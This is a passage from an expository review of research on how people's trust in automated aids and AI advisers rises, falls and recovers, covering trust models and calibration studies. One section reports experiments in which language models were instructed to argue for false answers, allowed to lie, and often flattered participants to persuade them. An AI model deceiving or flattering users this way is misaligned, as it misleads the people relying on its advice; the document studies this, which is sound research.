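| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loans | 76 | 78 | 85 |
| X-rays | 66 | 70 | 83 |
| Chemical plant | 67 | 67 | 79 |

Participants trusted the human expert most in all three tasks, the reverse of the schema's first prediction. Its second prediction was that people would forgive the expert more readily than the machines, but Rieger and colleagues found no sign of this. The fall in trust was also modest in the loan task, from 81 among people who saw only correct recommendations to 78 among those who saw the failure, and it narrowly missed statistical significance.

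Participants did underestimate the X-ray helper, putting its reliability at 77% on average when it was right at least 90% of the time. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a 2025 study of decision aids, still offers the schema as a possible reason people underestimate imperfect automation. The schema can't fully explain this, because in the loan task participants underestimated the human expert's reliability about as much as the machines'.

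In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023) used the X-ray task again in a follow-up experiment to find out why their results had disagreed with those of older studies. The human helper in those studies had not been an expert, so they presented the helper as an AI, an expert or a novice. Each participant worked through a period of perfect recommendations, then one with errors, then another perfect one.

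Participants trusted the expert most, the AI next and the novice least. The schema's first prediction therefore holds when the AI is compared with a novice but not when it is compared with an expert, and the older result may reflect how people see novices as much as how they see machines. Trust in all three helpers grew, fell after the errors and then recovered, and participants forgave the three about equally. In *Imperfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Manzey and colleagues describe the recovery as slow and report that trust in the AI stayed below trust in the expert throughout.

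The recovery is the strongest evidence against the all-or-nothing claim. If people had decided that the AI was broken, a run of correct answers should have done little to change their minds, just as nobody goes back to the faulty calculator because it gets 3 × 4 right. The finding on forgiveness needs more caution, because the experiment detected no difference between helpers but may have missed a small one, and researchers can't be sure how far participants believed they were working with an expert or an AI.

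Kares (2023), in *Trust in hybrid human‐automated decision‐support*, found something similar for a different kind of failure. In a study of personnel decisions such as hiring, one group saw a preselection of mostly male candidates, which suggested bias. People trusted fully automated decisions less than human ones, but they did not judge the apparent bias differently when a machine rather than a person had produced the list.

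None of this cancels the double standard in *Algorithm Aversion*. The results may differ because Rieger and colleagues' participants kept the final decision, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged if they chose it. People may tolerate mistakes in an adviser that they wouldn't tolerate in a replacement. But this can't be the only reason, because participants in the 2022 experiments changed their preference when they imagined being the person being assessed. Those who had worked on loans were more willing to have either kind of machine judge their own application than to have a human do it. Rieger and colleagues suggest that they expected a machine to be less biased. If so, participants wanted different things from software in different roles, rather than applying one general verdict to it.

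### Who thinks in all-or-nothing terms

A minority of users think about software in all-or-nothing terms, and the clearest evidence for this comes from questionnaire research. In *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues (2015) wrote questions to measure two parts of the schema, high expectations of automation and all-or-none thinking. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes all-or-none thinking as the belief that automation works either perfectly or not at all. In two studies, participants answered the questions, worked with automated aids that made mistakes, and reported how much they trusted the aids.

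The two parts of the schema, high expectations of automation and all-or-none thinking, were largely unrelated. Only all-or-none thinking was associated with a larger drop in trust after errors, so Merritt and colleagues suggest that it may represent the schema better on its own.

In the original account of the schema, people are disappointed by a program's mistakes because they expected perfection. Merritt and colleagues' results suggest that someone can expect excellent performance and still trust a program after a mistake, if they think of reliability as a matter of degree. Another person might stop trusting a program at its first error even though they expected little from it. The evidence is a correlation, however, and a third trait, such as general impatience, could explain both the answers and the loss of trust.

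Gibson, Capiola and colleagues, who wrote an updated version of the questionnaire, reported that the original had poor internal consistency, meaning that people's answers to questions about the same trait didn't agree well. Their version was more consistent but predicted people's views of an automated system about as well as the old one. Neither result shows what share of people think in all-or-none terms. But the scale could predict who would lose more trust only because some people hold the belief more strongly than others.

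The spread of confidence ratings in *Algorithm Aversion* gives a rough check on how many participants might have held the model to an all-or-nothing standard. If many had lost all confidence in the model while others kept theirs, the ratings would have moved towards the two ends of the scale, widening the spread. In all four experiments that varied what people saw, the ratings of participants who had seen only the model's results were no more spread out than the control group's. A small minority could still have lost all confidence without noticeably affecting the spread.

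Other people have firm preferences before they see any performance. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people split about equally when choosing between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings. *Do People Like Algorithms?* finds that at least a third of the people surveyed clearly preferred one or the other, and did not change their minds when given brief information in favour of the alternative. Some people who reject an algorithm after an error may never have wanted to use one.

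For most users, the first encounter matters in a more limited way. They know little about the system at that point and may greatly overestimate its accuracy, so they learn a lot from early errors. A large early drop in trust can therefore be a sensible correction. The later recovery in the X-ray experiment suggests that most people keep adjusting their trust after that.

The helpers in these experiments were statistical formulas, averages of people's guesses and simulated aids for a single task, and results may differ for language models. In one experiment, for example, a good record helped language models more than it helped human advisers. A chatbot also does many kinds of work, so a user who sees it get a sum wrong can stop using it for arithmetic but still use it to draft letters, instead of giving it up entirely. The experimenters either told participants the right answers or made the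 failure obvious, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a lease may never learn that the answer was wrong. Until she does, she is in much the same position as Logg and colleagues' participants, who took the algorithm's advice without having seen it fail.

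## How trust in machines rises and falls by degrees

Most of the experiments on all-or-nothing standards asked people only once or a few times how much they trusted a machine. Two people can give the same final rating even if one's trust rose slowly and the other's fell from a high level. Some engineers have therefore asked people to rate the same machine repeatedly, often after every task, and tried to estimate how much each success or failure changes the rating.

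### A simulated plant

This work goes back to 1992, when John Lee, who later co-wrote Lee and See's review, and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants could control each of its two pumps and its heater by hand or leave it on automatic. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), they completed 60 trials over three days, including ten for training, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. Pump faults began on trials 26 and 40.

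Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and fell a long way at each fault, but it neither stayed down for good nor bounced straight back. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports that passing and continuous faults both went on affecting trust for several trials. Lee and Moray described the pattern with an equation, which *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) gives in this form:

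trust now = φ₁ × trust before + A₁ × performance now + A₂ × fault now + A₂φ₃ × fault before + random variation

Performance is the plant's output, and the φs and As are constants the researchers estimated from the ratings. The first term makes recovery gradual, because it carries trust over from one trial to the next. If φ₁ were 0.8 and nothing else changed, 80% of a drop in trust would remain after one trial, 64% after two and 51% after three.

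Other early experiments on process control had similar results. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) reports that temporary errors wore down operators' trust even when the errors did no lasting harm to the system. It also reports that trust had several levels, possibly a continuous range, rather than just two.

Lee's later experiments with the plant connected these ratings to what operators did. An equation that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the three automatic controllers. Operators also checked the automation more often when they didn't trust it, as the bookkeeper's colleague did in her first months. *The dynamics of trust* compared automation with human partners in a similar simulated plant. In its first experiment, trust and the amount of work people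 handed over were related in the same way for both, but less strongly for human partners.

### Three regularities

Later researchers have identified three regularities in how trust changes. Trust after one task depends heavily on trust after the previous task (continuity). A failure lowers trust more than a success raises it (negativity bias). Trust settles as people gain experience with the same machine (stabilisation).

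Failures were rare in the simulated plant, so they might have weighed more simply because they were surprising. Yang and colleagues tested this with an aid that failed often. They showed 75 adults 150 pictures, then gave them 40 trials in which they picked which of two pictures they had seen. In each trial, participants answered, saw an image-recognition aid's suggestion, answered again, and learned whether their final answer was right. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the participant.

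| Participant's first answer | Aid's suggestion | Final answer | Average change in trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Failures still changed trust more than successes did, even with an aid that was wrong in 12 of 40 trials. Trust fell most when a wrong suggestion led a participant to abandon a correct answer. It fell less when participants ignored the wrong suggestion and answered correctly, though the aid had performed no better. A correct suggestion raised trust more when the participant's own first answer had been wrong.

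A rough calculation from these figures suggests that an aid has to be right about three times in four to keep people's trust steady. When participants were right both times, a wrong suggestion lowered trust about three times as much as a right one raised it (3.7 against 1.2). When participants were wrong both times, the ratio was about 2.6. In a separate experiment, Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues found a similar threshold of about 70% accuracy, below which trust fell and above which it rose.

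By the last trial, trust averaged 57 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid. Someone who saw machines as either working or broken would have classed all three as broken, since even the best had made four mistakes. As in the earlier experiments, though, the averages don't rule out a minority of people who trusted an aid either completely or not at all, and Yang and colleagues excluded extreme values from their analysis of changes in trust.

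Picking out familiar pictures is very different from most work. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) looked for the three regularities in 50 licensed pharmacists, who checked whether the pills in a photograph matched a prescription with help from a real pill-recognition AI. The AI is normally right 98.5% of the time, but the researchers chose images that lowered its accuracy to about 79%. Each pharmacist completed 100 trials with each of two forms of assistance, learned after every trial whether the AI had been right, and rated their trust in it from 0 to 100.

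All three regularities appeared. A correct output changed trust by 2.98 points on average, and an incorrect one by 15.80, roughly five times as much. The changes became smaller with experience, and each further error moved trust by about 0.4 points less than the one before. The circumstances of the error mattered here too. When the AI interrupted a pharmacist to dispute a correct decision to accept the pills, trust fell by about 18 points. When the AI and the pharmacist both wrongly rejected the right pills, and the AI did not interrupt, trust fell by about 11, though that figure is based on only 22 cases. Kim and colleagues warn that errors might affect trust differently at the AI's usual accuracy, where people would see them far less often.

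X. Jessie Yang co-wrote both studies, so they are not fully independent. But researchers elsewhere have found similar rises and falls in trust. In *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians’ Trust*, pedestrians rated their trust in the signals that automated vehicles show them. The average rating rose from 4.75 to 5.32 after they saw the signals work properly, then fell to 4.04 after they also saw malfunctions.

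People may not need a special mental ability to adjust their trust in this way. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* treats calibration as a product of ordinary learning and memory, in which people come to expect a certain level of performance from a system through repeated experience with it. People learn which of two bus routes is more punctual in much the same way, and one late bus is rarely enough for them to decide.

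### Guo and Yang's model

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, combined the three regularities in one model. They represent a person's trust after each task by a Beta distribution, a probability curve over the numbers from 0 to 1. Two positive numbers determine its shape, and its average serves as the prediction of how much the person trusts the machine:

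trust = a ÷ (a + b)

The first number, a, works like a running total of evidence for the machine, and b like a running total of evidence against it. The model adds a fixed amount, ws, to a after each success and another fixed amount, wf, to b after each failure. The starting values of a and b represent the attitude the person brings to the first task. These starting values, along with ws and wf, can differ from person to person.

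Guo and Yang illustrate the model with ws = 20 and wf = 50. Suppose the owner of the bookkeeper's firm has these weights, and her trust in the invoice program starts at a = 80 and b = 20, which gives 80 ÷ 100 = 0.80. If the program gets the next job right, a rises to 100 and her trust rises to 100 ÷ 120 = 0.83. If it gets the job wrong, b rises to 70 and her trust falls to 80 ÷ 150 = 0.53. The table shows her trust through that failure and two more, with ten successes after each of the first two failures.

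| What happens | a | b | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 80 | 20 | 0.80 |
| First failure | 80 | 70 | 0.53 |
| Ten successes | 280 | 70 | 0.80 |
| Second failure | 280 | 120 | 0.70 |
| Ten successes | 480 | 120 | 0.80 |
| Third failure | 480 | 170 | 0.74 |

Each failure adds the same 50 to b, but it lowers her trust by less each time because the totals have grown. This is how the model reproduces stabilisation. The later failures are not quicker to repair, though. Each one takes ten successes to make up, because later successes also move her trust by less. In general, the number of successes needed to return to a given level of trust is

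(wf ÷ ws) × trust ÷ (1 − trust)

The owner needs 2.5 × 0.80 ÷ 0.20 = 10 successes to return to her earlier trust of 0.80. If her trust had been 0.90, she would have needed 23 successes to get back to it, and at 0.50 only three. High trust takes longer to restore even if the person applies the same two weights throughout.

The model also limits negativity bias, because someone who expects little from a program has little trust to lose. Suppose a more sceptical owner has the same weights but begins with a = 20 and b = 80, so her trust is 0.20. One success would raise it to 0.33, while one failure would lower it only to 0.13. When a and b add up to 100, a failure has a larger effect than a success only if trust is above about a third.

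Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who had worked with four simulated drones on a surveillance mission. Participants steered the drones with a joystick while looking for threats in the images the drones sent back. The drones' own threat detection was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and participants reported their trust after each of 100 trials. For each person, Guo and Yang estimated the typical weights from the other 38 and adjusted them to that person's first ten ratings. They then predicted the remaining ratings, updating the weights with the person's actual rating every ten trials.

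The predictions had an average error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, using a measure that gives extra weight to large misses. Lee and Moray's type of equation had an error of 0.101 on the same data, and a third model, Optimo, had an error of 0.139. Guo and Yang had to modify the other two models so that all three used only the drones' record. This may have put Optimo at a disadvantage, since it normally also uses what the person does. They think their model did better partly because the others apply a linear rule, under which a failure has the same effect on the hundredth trial as on the first.

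Not everyone followed the model. Guo and Yang sorted the participants into three types:

- Bayesian decision makers, whose trust moved with the drones' performance and then settled, as the model predicts. Bayesian refers to the standard mathematical rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence.
- Oscillators, whose trust kept swinging up and down.
- Disbelievers, whose trust stayed low throughout. Four participants reported very low trust almost all the time.

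None of these types quite fits the all-or-nothing claim. A disbeliever has made up their mind about the drones, but the drones' mistakes can't have caused that if trust was low from the beginning. An oscillator reacts strongly to recent events, but their trust keeps rising and falling, which wouldn't happen if they had given up on the drones. There were only 39 people, so the group sizes are weak evidence of how common each type is among users in general.

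### Where trust settles

The model also predicts where trust ends up after a long run of tasks. If a machine succeeds with a constant probability r, the starting values gradually cease to matter and trust approaches

r × ws ÷ (r × ws + (1 − r) × wf)

If the program is 90% reliable, the firm owner's trust settles at 18 ÷ (18 + 5) = 0.78. If she gave successes and failures equal weight, the weights would cancel and her trust would settle at r, the program's true reliability. The next table shows how this level changes as the weight on failures rises and ws stays at 20.

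| Weight of a failure (wf) | 70% reliable | 80% reliable | 90% reliable | 100% reliable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

With a weight of 2,000, the owner trusts a perfect program completely and any other program hardly at all. The first failure would cut her trust from 0.80 to 0.04, and she would need 400 successes in a row to restore it. This is close to the all-or-none thinking that some people report in questionnaires. In this model, an all-or-nothing user follows the same rule as everyone else but with a far more extreme weight, so the all-or-nothing claim is about how large that weight usually is.

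The evidence suggests that this ratio is modest for most people. Guo and Yang found that the weight of a failure (wf) was generally larger than the weight of a success (ws), but they do not report a typical ratio. The picture experiment allows a rough estimate. If trust had settled by the end of its 40 trials, a failure would have needed between 1.4 and 2 times the weight of a success to produce the average ratings of 57, 74 and 82. This is only an indication, because trust may not have settled in 40 trials and an average over many people may not describe any individual. But a ratio of ten, as in the third row of the table, would have left average trust far lower than participants reported.

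Any ratio above one makes trust settle below the machine's reliability. Someone who gives a rating of 78 out of 100 may be allowing for the harm a failure would do, as the owner did when she kept checking payments, as well as for how often failures happen. The rating therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they distrust the machine or expect 78 successes in 100 tasks. Ratings alone can't show whether someone has misjudged how often failures happen.

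All of these calculations assume that the user sees each success and failure immediately. Guo and Yang describe a home robot that reminds an elderly person of a medical appointment that the doctor has since moved. The person goes to the surgery, finds out about the change, and trusts the robot a little less. If nobody had told them, the model would have added nothing to b. Guo and Yang also assume that every outcome is either a success or a failure, and that the machine's ability stays constant.

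### Drivers whose car swerved

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, had 40 drivers use a simulated car that steered itself along 33 kilometres of motorway. The drivers could watch videos on a tablet while the car drove, but they remained responsible for safety and could take over at any time. In the last of three drives, the car twice swerved hard into the neighbouring lane, for about 20 seconds each time. Half the drivers experienced this near the beginning of the drive and half near the end. The researchers asked drivers over an intercom, eight times per drive, to rate their current trust in the system from 1 to 7.

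Trust fell by 31% on average after an early failure and by 35% after a late one. Among the drivers whose car failed early, trust was rising again ten seconds after the second swerve and had fully recovered by the end of the drive. These drivers watched the road more closely when the failures started and less closely once the car was driving normally. They also went back to the videos, which suggests they had not concluded that the automation was broken.

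This recovery fits Guo and Yang's model, but the results on timing do not. The model predicts a smaller drop in trust after a late failure, because the driver has by then seen many more kilometres of good driving. Ebinger and colleagues also expected a smaller drop, because they thought experienced drivers would understand the system better, but they found no reliable difference. They could have missed a moderate one, since each group had 20 drivers and reactions varied widely. The early group also had some experience, because everyone had already completed two drives. The researchers told them that each drive used a different version of the system, but drivers who thought the versions were similar would have had half an hour of experience before the first serious failure.

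The first two drives raise another problem for the model, which doesn't account for risk. The safe drive took place in sunshine with a highly reliable car. In the risky drive, it rained heavily, the car sometimes drifted slightly towards the lane marking, and drivers believed that half their payment depended on how the drive went. Average trust was 5.72 in the safe drive and 3.77 in the risky one. Drivers took control an average of 3.3 times in the risky drive, compared with 1.3 times in the safe one, and spent 27% of the time looking at the video instead of 42%. The drifting may have counted as a series of small failures, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the rain and the money. But it would be sensible to trust the same car less in heavy rain, and a model that only adds up past successes and failures can't account for that.

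### When the machine gets better or worse

Lee and See use the term temporal specificity for how closely trust follows changes in what a machine can do over time. Researchers can test this directly with a machine that steadily improves or deteriorates. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) asked online participants to judge whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares, with a split of 51 to 49. After giving a first answer, participants saw an automated aid's recommendation and could change their minds. Over 300 trials in six blocks, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants rated their trust every ten trials, and the researchers analysed data from 80 people.

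Stated trust hardly changed in either group. But over time, people whose aid was improving became somewhat more likely to switch to its recommendation when it disagreed with their first answer, and people whose aid was getting worse became less likely to. The difference between the two trends was clear, though neither trend was statistically reliable on its own. In an earlier experiment with a similar design, reported in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* by Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, trust fell in both groups, including the one whose aid was improving.

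This result is not strong evidence against theories in which trust follows performance. Holland and colleagues never told participants which answers were right, and with a split of 51 to 49, participants could hardly tell by looking. The model's main assumption therefore didn't hold, so the model doesn't predict what they should have done.

They couldn't see how reliable the aid was, but their use of its advice may have followed its reliability because they were responding to doubts about their own answers. A perfect aid disagrees with someone only when that person is wrong, whereas an aid that is right half the time disagrees mostly when the person is right, provided that the person does better than chance. If people feel less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones, they will give way more often to the better aid without noticing that it is better. The experiment did not test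 this explanation, but the possibility is a reason not to treat a change in reliance as proof of a change in trust.

Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, then repeated the task with another 80 people, this time revealing the true answer after every trial. Because participants saw each success and failure, we can calculate what the model predicts. Both groups saw 225 successes and 75 failures over the 300 trials, in opposite orders. With the firm owner's weights and starting values, trust in the improving aid would rise from 0.31 after the first block to 0.55 by the end, while trust in the worsening aid would fall from 0.98 to 0.55 over the same period. Both groups would end at the same level because the model depends only on how many successes and failures they saw.

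Neither part of that prediction came true. Trust didn't change reliably across the blocks in either group, and people who had started with the reliable aid trusted it more throughout. Holland and Neyedli suggest that participants judged the aid early and then paid less attention to how well it performed. Their statistical test seems to treat each person's six blocks as if they came from different people, which would make the gap between the groups look more certain than it is. The lack of visible change in trust is harder to dismiss, because reliability had doubled for one group and halved for the other.

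Participants in the picture experiment and the pharmacists also got feedback, and their trust did move with the machine's performance. But they rated their trust after every trial, just after learning whether the machine had been right, whereas Holland and Neyedli asked only once every ten trials. Asking right after a mistake prompts people to react to it. Some of the fine adjustment in the trial-by-trial studies may therefore depend on the questions, and people who are just doing a job may revise their trust less often. The drivers are some evidence against this, since their attention to the road rose and fell without anyone asking about it.

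Guo and Yang could fairly reply that their model assumes a machine of constant ability. That restriction matters for AI systems, which developers often update. Suppose the firm's owner has watched a program that is 90% reliable do 300 jobs, and her trust has settled at 0.78. An update then makes the program worse, and it gets only 12 of the next 20 jobs right. With the same weights as before, her trust would fall by only 0.03, to 0.75, a much smaller drop than a single failure caused on the first day. The eight new failures add little to the totals built up over 300 jobs.

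## Whether users can tell how reliable an AI system is

Many of the experiments described so far gave participants ground-truth feedback, meaning that they learned the correct answer after making a decision. Someone who asks a chatbot for legal advice may never find out whether the advice was correct.

Researchers disagree about what people learn about an adviser's reliability when nobody tells them the right answers. One group of experiments suggests that a chatbot can be wrong repeatedly without losing its influence. Other research suggests that people can learn which advisers to trust by using their own knowledge as a rough check.

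### Advisers that were always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this question. In the first, 123 psychology students answered 30 hard two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They got about half right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, a language model that OpenAI has since retired, in separate conversations of up to five minutes. After each conversation, the student answered the question again and then learned which option was correct.

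The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The fifth conversation, which was the test, covered the question the student had been least sure about, and the model always argued against the student's first answer.

Students ended up with their adviser's answer 95% of the time if the adviser had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. The 61% overstates the adviser's influence, because students who are nearly guessing often switch answers anyway. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, so the adviser still had some influence after giving four wrong answers out of four.

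In the second experiment, another 128 students went through the same procedure but weren't told the correct answers. The three figures were 90%, 88% and 89%, so the adviser's record made no visible difference.

The first two experiments took place at different times, and both tested students on questions they knew little about. A third experiment, with 420 students, dealt with both problems. The researchers randomly chose which students got feedback, and the final question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Students were on average 95% sure of their answer, and the model always argued for the wrong answer.

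| Experiment and condition | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: unsure students, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: unsure students, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: confident students, feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: confident students, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: confident adults, feedback, AI adviser | 90% | 55% | not tested |
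| 4: confident adults, feedback, human adviser | 51% | 45% | not tested |

The figures show how often participants ended up with the adviser's answer to the final question. The 67%, 21%, 48% and 38% in the paper's abstract all come from the third experiment. They are lower than the figures from the first two experiments because the model had to change students' minds about answers they felt sure of. The gap between 48% and 38% could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that a bad adviser is more persuasive than a good one.

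Students who had learned that their adviser was reliable gave up a correct answer more often than students who had learned nothing about it (67% against 38%). The first group's trust was reasonable, because the adviser had been right in all four earlier conversations, including two in which the students had been confidently wrong. Their trust misled them only because the researchers had arranged for the adviser to lie in the fifth conversation. Feedback helped students judge the adviser's record, but it didn't protect them from a sudden change in its reliability.

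Other students in the third experiment saw only a one-line message stating an answer, with no conversation. They adopted the answer far less often than students who had a conversation, but those given feedback still adopted it more often from the source that had always been right (25%) than from the one that had always been wrong (6%). Students may therefore have learned something as simple as "this source is usually wrong", which doesn't require any sense of a relationship with the adviser.

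### Noticing errors without losing trust

Students who got no feedback could sometimes recognize bad arguments. In the early conversations of the third experiment, when the model disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was true and 48% if it was false. In the second experiment, they rated the always-right adviser as making fewer errors than the other two. But on the final question, they were no less likely to accept the answer of an adviser whose earlier claims they had resisted.

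Jones and colleagues suggest that students felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. If so, people may need feedback less to spot errors than to hold them against the adviser. The researchers did not directly measure what students concluded after each conversation, so this explanation remains tentative.

Resistance to false claims also depended on how confident participants were. Across the four experiments, the model moved participants who were 50% sure of an answer about as easily towards a falsehood as towards the truth. When participants were 90% sure, the model was about 17 percentage points more successful when it argued for the truth. However, confidence was a poor guide to accuracy on these questions, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Participants who considered themselves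 knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability resisted no better than the others.

Students who knew their adviser was unreliable still couldn't tell why. In the first experiment, they rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations for the adviser that was always wrong. The cause matters because an adviser that is honestly mistaken about physics may still be useful for drafting a letter, whereas one instructed to mislead could do so on any subject.

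These results should also be applied to ordinary chatbots with caution because the deception was deliberate. A system that makes unintentional mistakes might hesitate or contradict itself in ways that help the user, and few systems are wrong every time. The students had no money at stake and only five short conversations in one sitting. The researchers tested people without feedback only in the two student samples, both from one US university.

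### Human advisers and flattery

For the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited 386 adults online. Some served as advisers, and the others received feedback and advice from either a human adviser or GPT-5. Across all five conversations, participants ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. Those figures include conversations in which the adviser defended the answer the participant already held, so they don't measure how often people changed their minds. In first conversations where participant and adviser disagreed, participants ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 50% of the time.

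The human advisers were ordinary participants who had to defend an assigned answer whether or not they believed it, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. A good record did little to increase trust in them, perhaps because they explained even correct answers badly. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people trust AI more than they trust human experts. In the experiments by Rieger and colleagues, participants trusted a human expert more than an AI.

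Jones and colleagues conclude from these results that trust in language models starts high and is more often lost than gained. The evidence for the second claim is mixed. The always-right AI won 83% of its first disagreements and 90% of its final ones, which was not a reliable increase. But the model had argued for the truth more often in the first conversations than in the last, and an exploratory comparison that accounted for this found a rise from 74% to 90%.

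The researchers also used a language model to label 3,563 conversations from the four experiments for features such as mathematical argument, appeals to authority and flattery. Flattery was the feature most consistently linked with persuading participants. When the AI flattered a participant in its first message, the odds that they would accept its answer were about 2.5 times as high, after allowing for how the participant had opened the conversation. The experiments didn't randomly assign flattery, so the AI may have complimented people who already sounded easy to persuade. Flattery may help an AI persuade people, but it isn't essential, since GPT-5 was still very persuasive when it flattered people in only 8% of comparable conversations, against 40% for GPT-4.5.

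### One's own judgement as a check

The main evidence on the other side comes from an experiment with recorded human advisers. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, showed 46 volunteers two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second and asked which held more. Participants answered and rated their confidence, heard the opinion of one of four advisers, and then answered again. The advisers differed in how often they were right and in how well their stated confidence matched their accuracy. Half the participants got no feedback, but they still came to value the more accurate advisers.

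Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people use their own confidence in place of feedback. If someone is certain of an answer, she can be equally certain that anyone who disagrees is wrong, and trust them less next time. If she is unsure, a disagreement tells her little. Even simple agreement carries some information. Suppose a user is right with probability a and an adviser with probability b on two-option questions, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

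agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

| User's own accuracy | Agreement with an adviser that is 60% accurate | Agreement with an adviser that is 90% accurate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 54% | 66% |
| 90% | 58% | 82% |

A user who is right 90% of the time agrees with the more reliable of the two advisers clearly more often, but a user who is guessing agrees with both equally often, so she can't learn from her agreement which is more reliable, however long she uses them. A user's confidence in her own answers helps because it lets her give more weight to the questions she is probably right about.

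This largely reconciles the two sets of results. Jones and colleagues chose the early questions so that each student had been confidently right about half and confidently wrong about the other half. They also had the adviser agree with the student exactly half the time. On those questions, students were in the top row of the table even when they felt sure. The researchers acknowledge that this design could have prevented students from learning through agreement. Their results without feedback therefore show what happens when users have no useful knowledge of their own, but don't rule out that users with some knowledge could learn.

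How well users can judge a chatbot's answer varies with the question. The firm's owner would notice a wrong answer about payroll rules she has applied for ten years, but she would be close to guessing whether an answer about employment law in another country was right. People often turn to a chatbot because they don't know the answer, and that lack of knowledge makes checking the reply both more necessary and more difficult.

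A chatbot can also interfere with the check. The recorded advisers only stated an opinion, adding "I'm sure" or "I think", whereas a chatbot gives reasons and replies to objections. It may talk a user out of the judgement she needed to recognise the advice as bad. If she then remembers the chatbot as having corrected her, she will trust it more because of its mistake.

The formula also requires the assistant's errors to be independent of the user's. If a user is right 70% of the time, an assistant that repeats whatever she already believes is also right 70% of the time, but it agrees with her on every question. If she judged by agreement, it would look better to her than an independent assistant that is right 90% of the time and agrees with her on 66% of questions. Pescetelli and Yeung found that when the adviser's errors were correlated with the participant's, people without feedback formed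 different patterns of trust from people with it. Chatbots that share common misconceptions, or tend to agree with their users, would create the same problem.

Asking a second AI source doesn't always help users judge reliability, because the two sources may share a model or training data. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), agreement between sources of AI advice made people rely on the advice more, even though agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was correct.

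### Learning to read a confidence score

Some AI systems state how confident they are, which could help a user who cannot judge the answer itself, but the stated confidence is often too high. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn to correct for this.

Researchers showed 200 people an animation of moving coloured dots, then an AI's verdict on which colour had more, with a confidence score from 0% to 100%. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether they had judged correctly. The two colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the score could help them decide. The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but the researchers varied how its scores related to its accuracy between groups.

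| How the AI's scores behaved | Correct judgements, first ten trials | Correct judgements, last ten of 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (more confident when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for scores that were too high or too low about as well as they learned to read the standard ones. Reversed scores were harder to learn. Of the participants who saw them, 44% still got no more than 60% of the last 20 trials right, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. Those who failed to learn mostly ended up ignoring the score.

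Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which each participant converts the AI's stated confidence, c, into their own estimate that it is right, v:

log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = trust + sensitivity × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

Trust here is a general tendency to believe the AI, and sensitivity is how much weight the participant gives to its confidence score. In the group that saw scores that were too high, estimated trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9 over the 50 trials, while sensitivity rose from about 0.5 to about 2.8. When the AI gave a score of 60%, a typical participant would have put its chance of being right at about 70% at the start, but only about a third by the end. Participants were still more likely to believe the AI when its score was higher, so they had learned more than a general suspicion of it.

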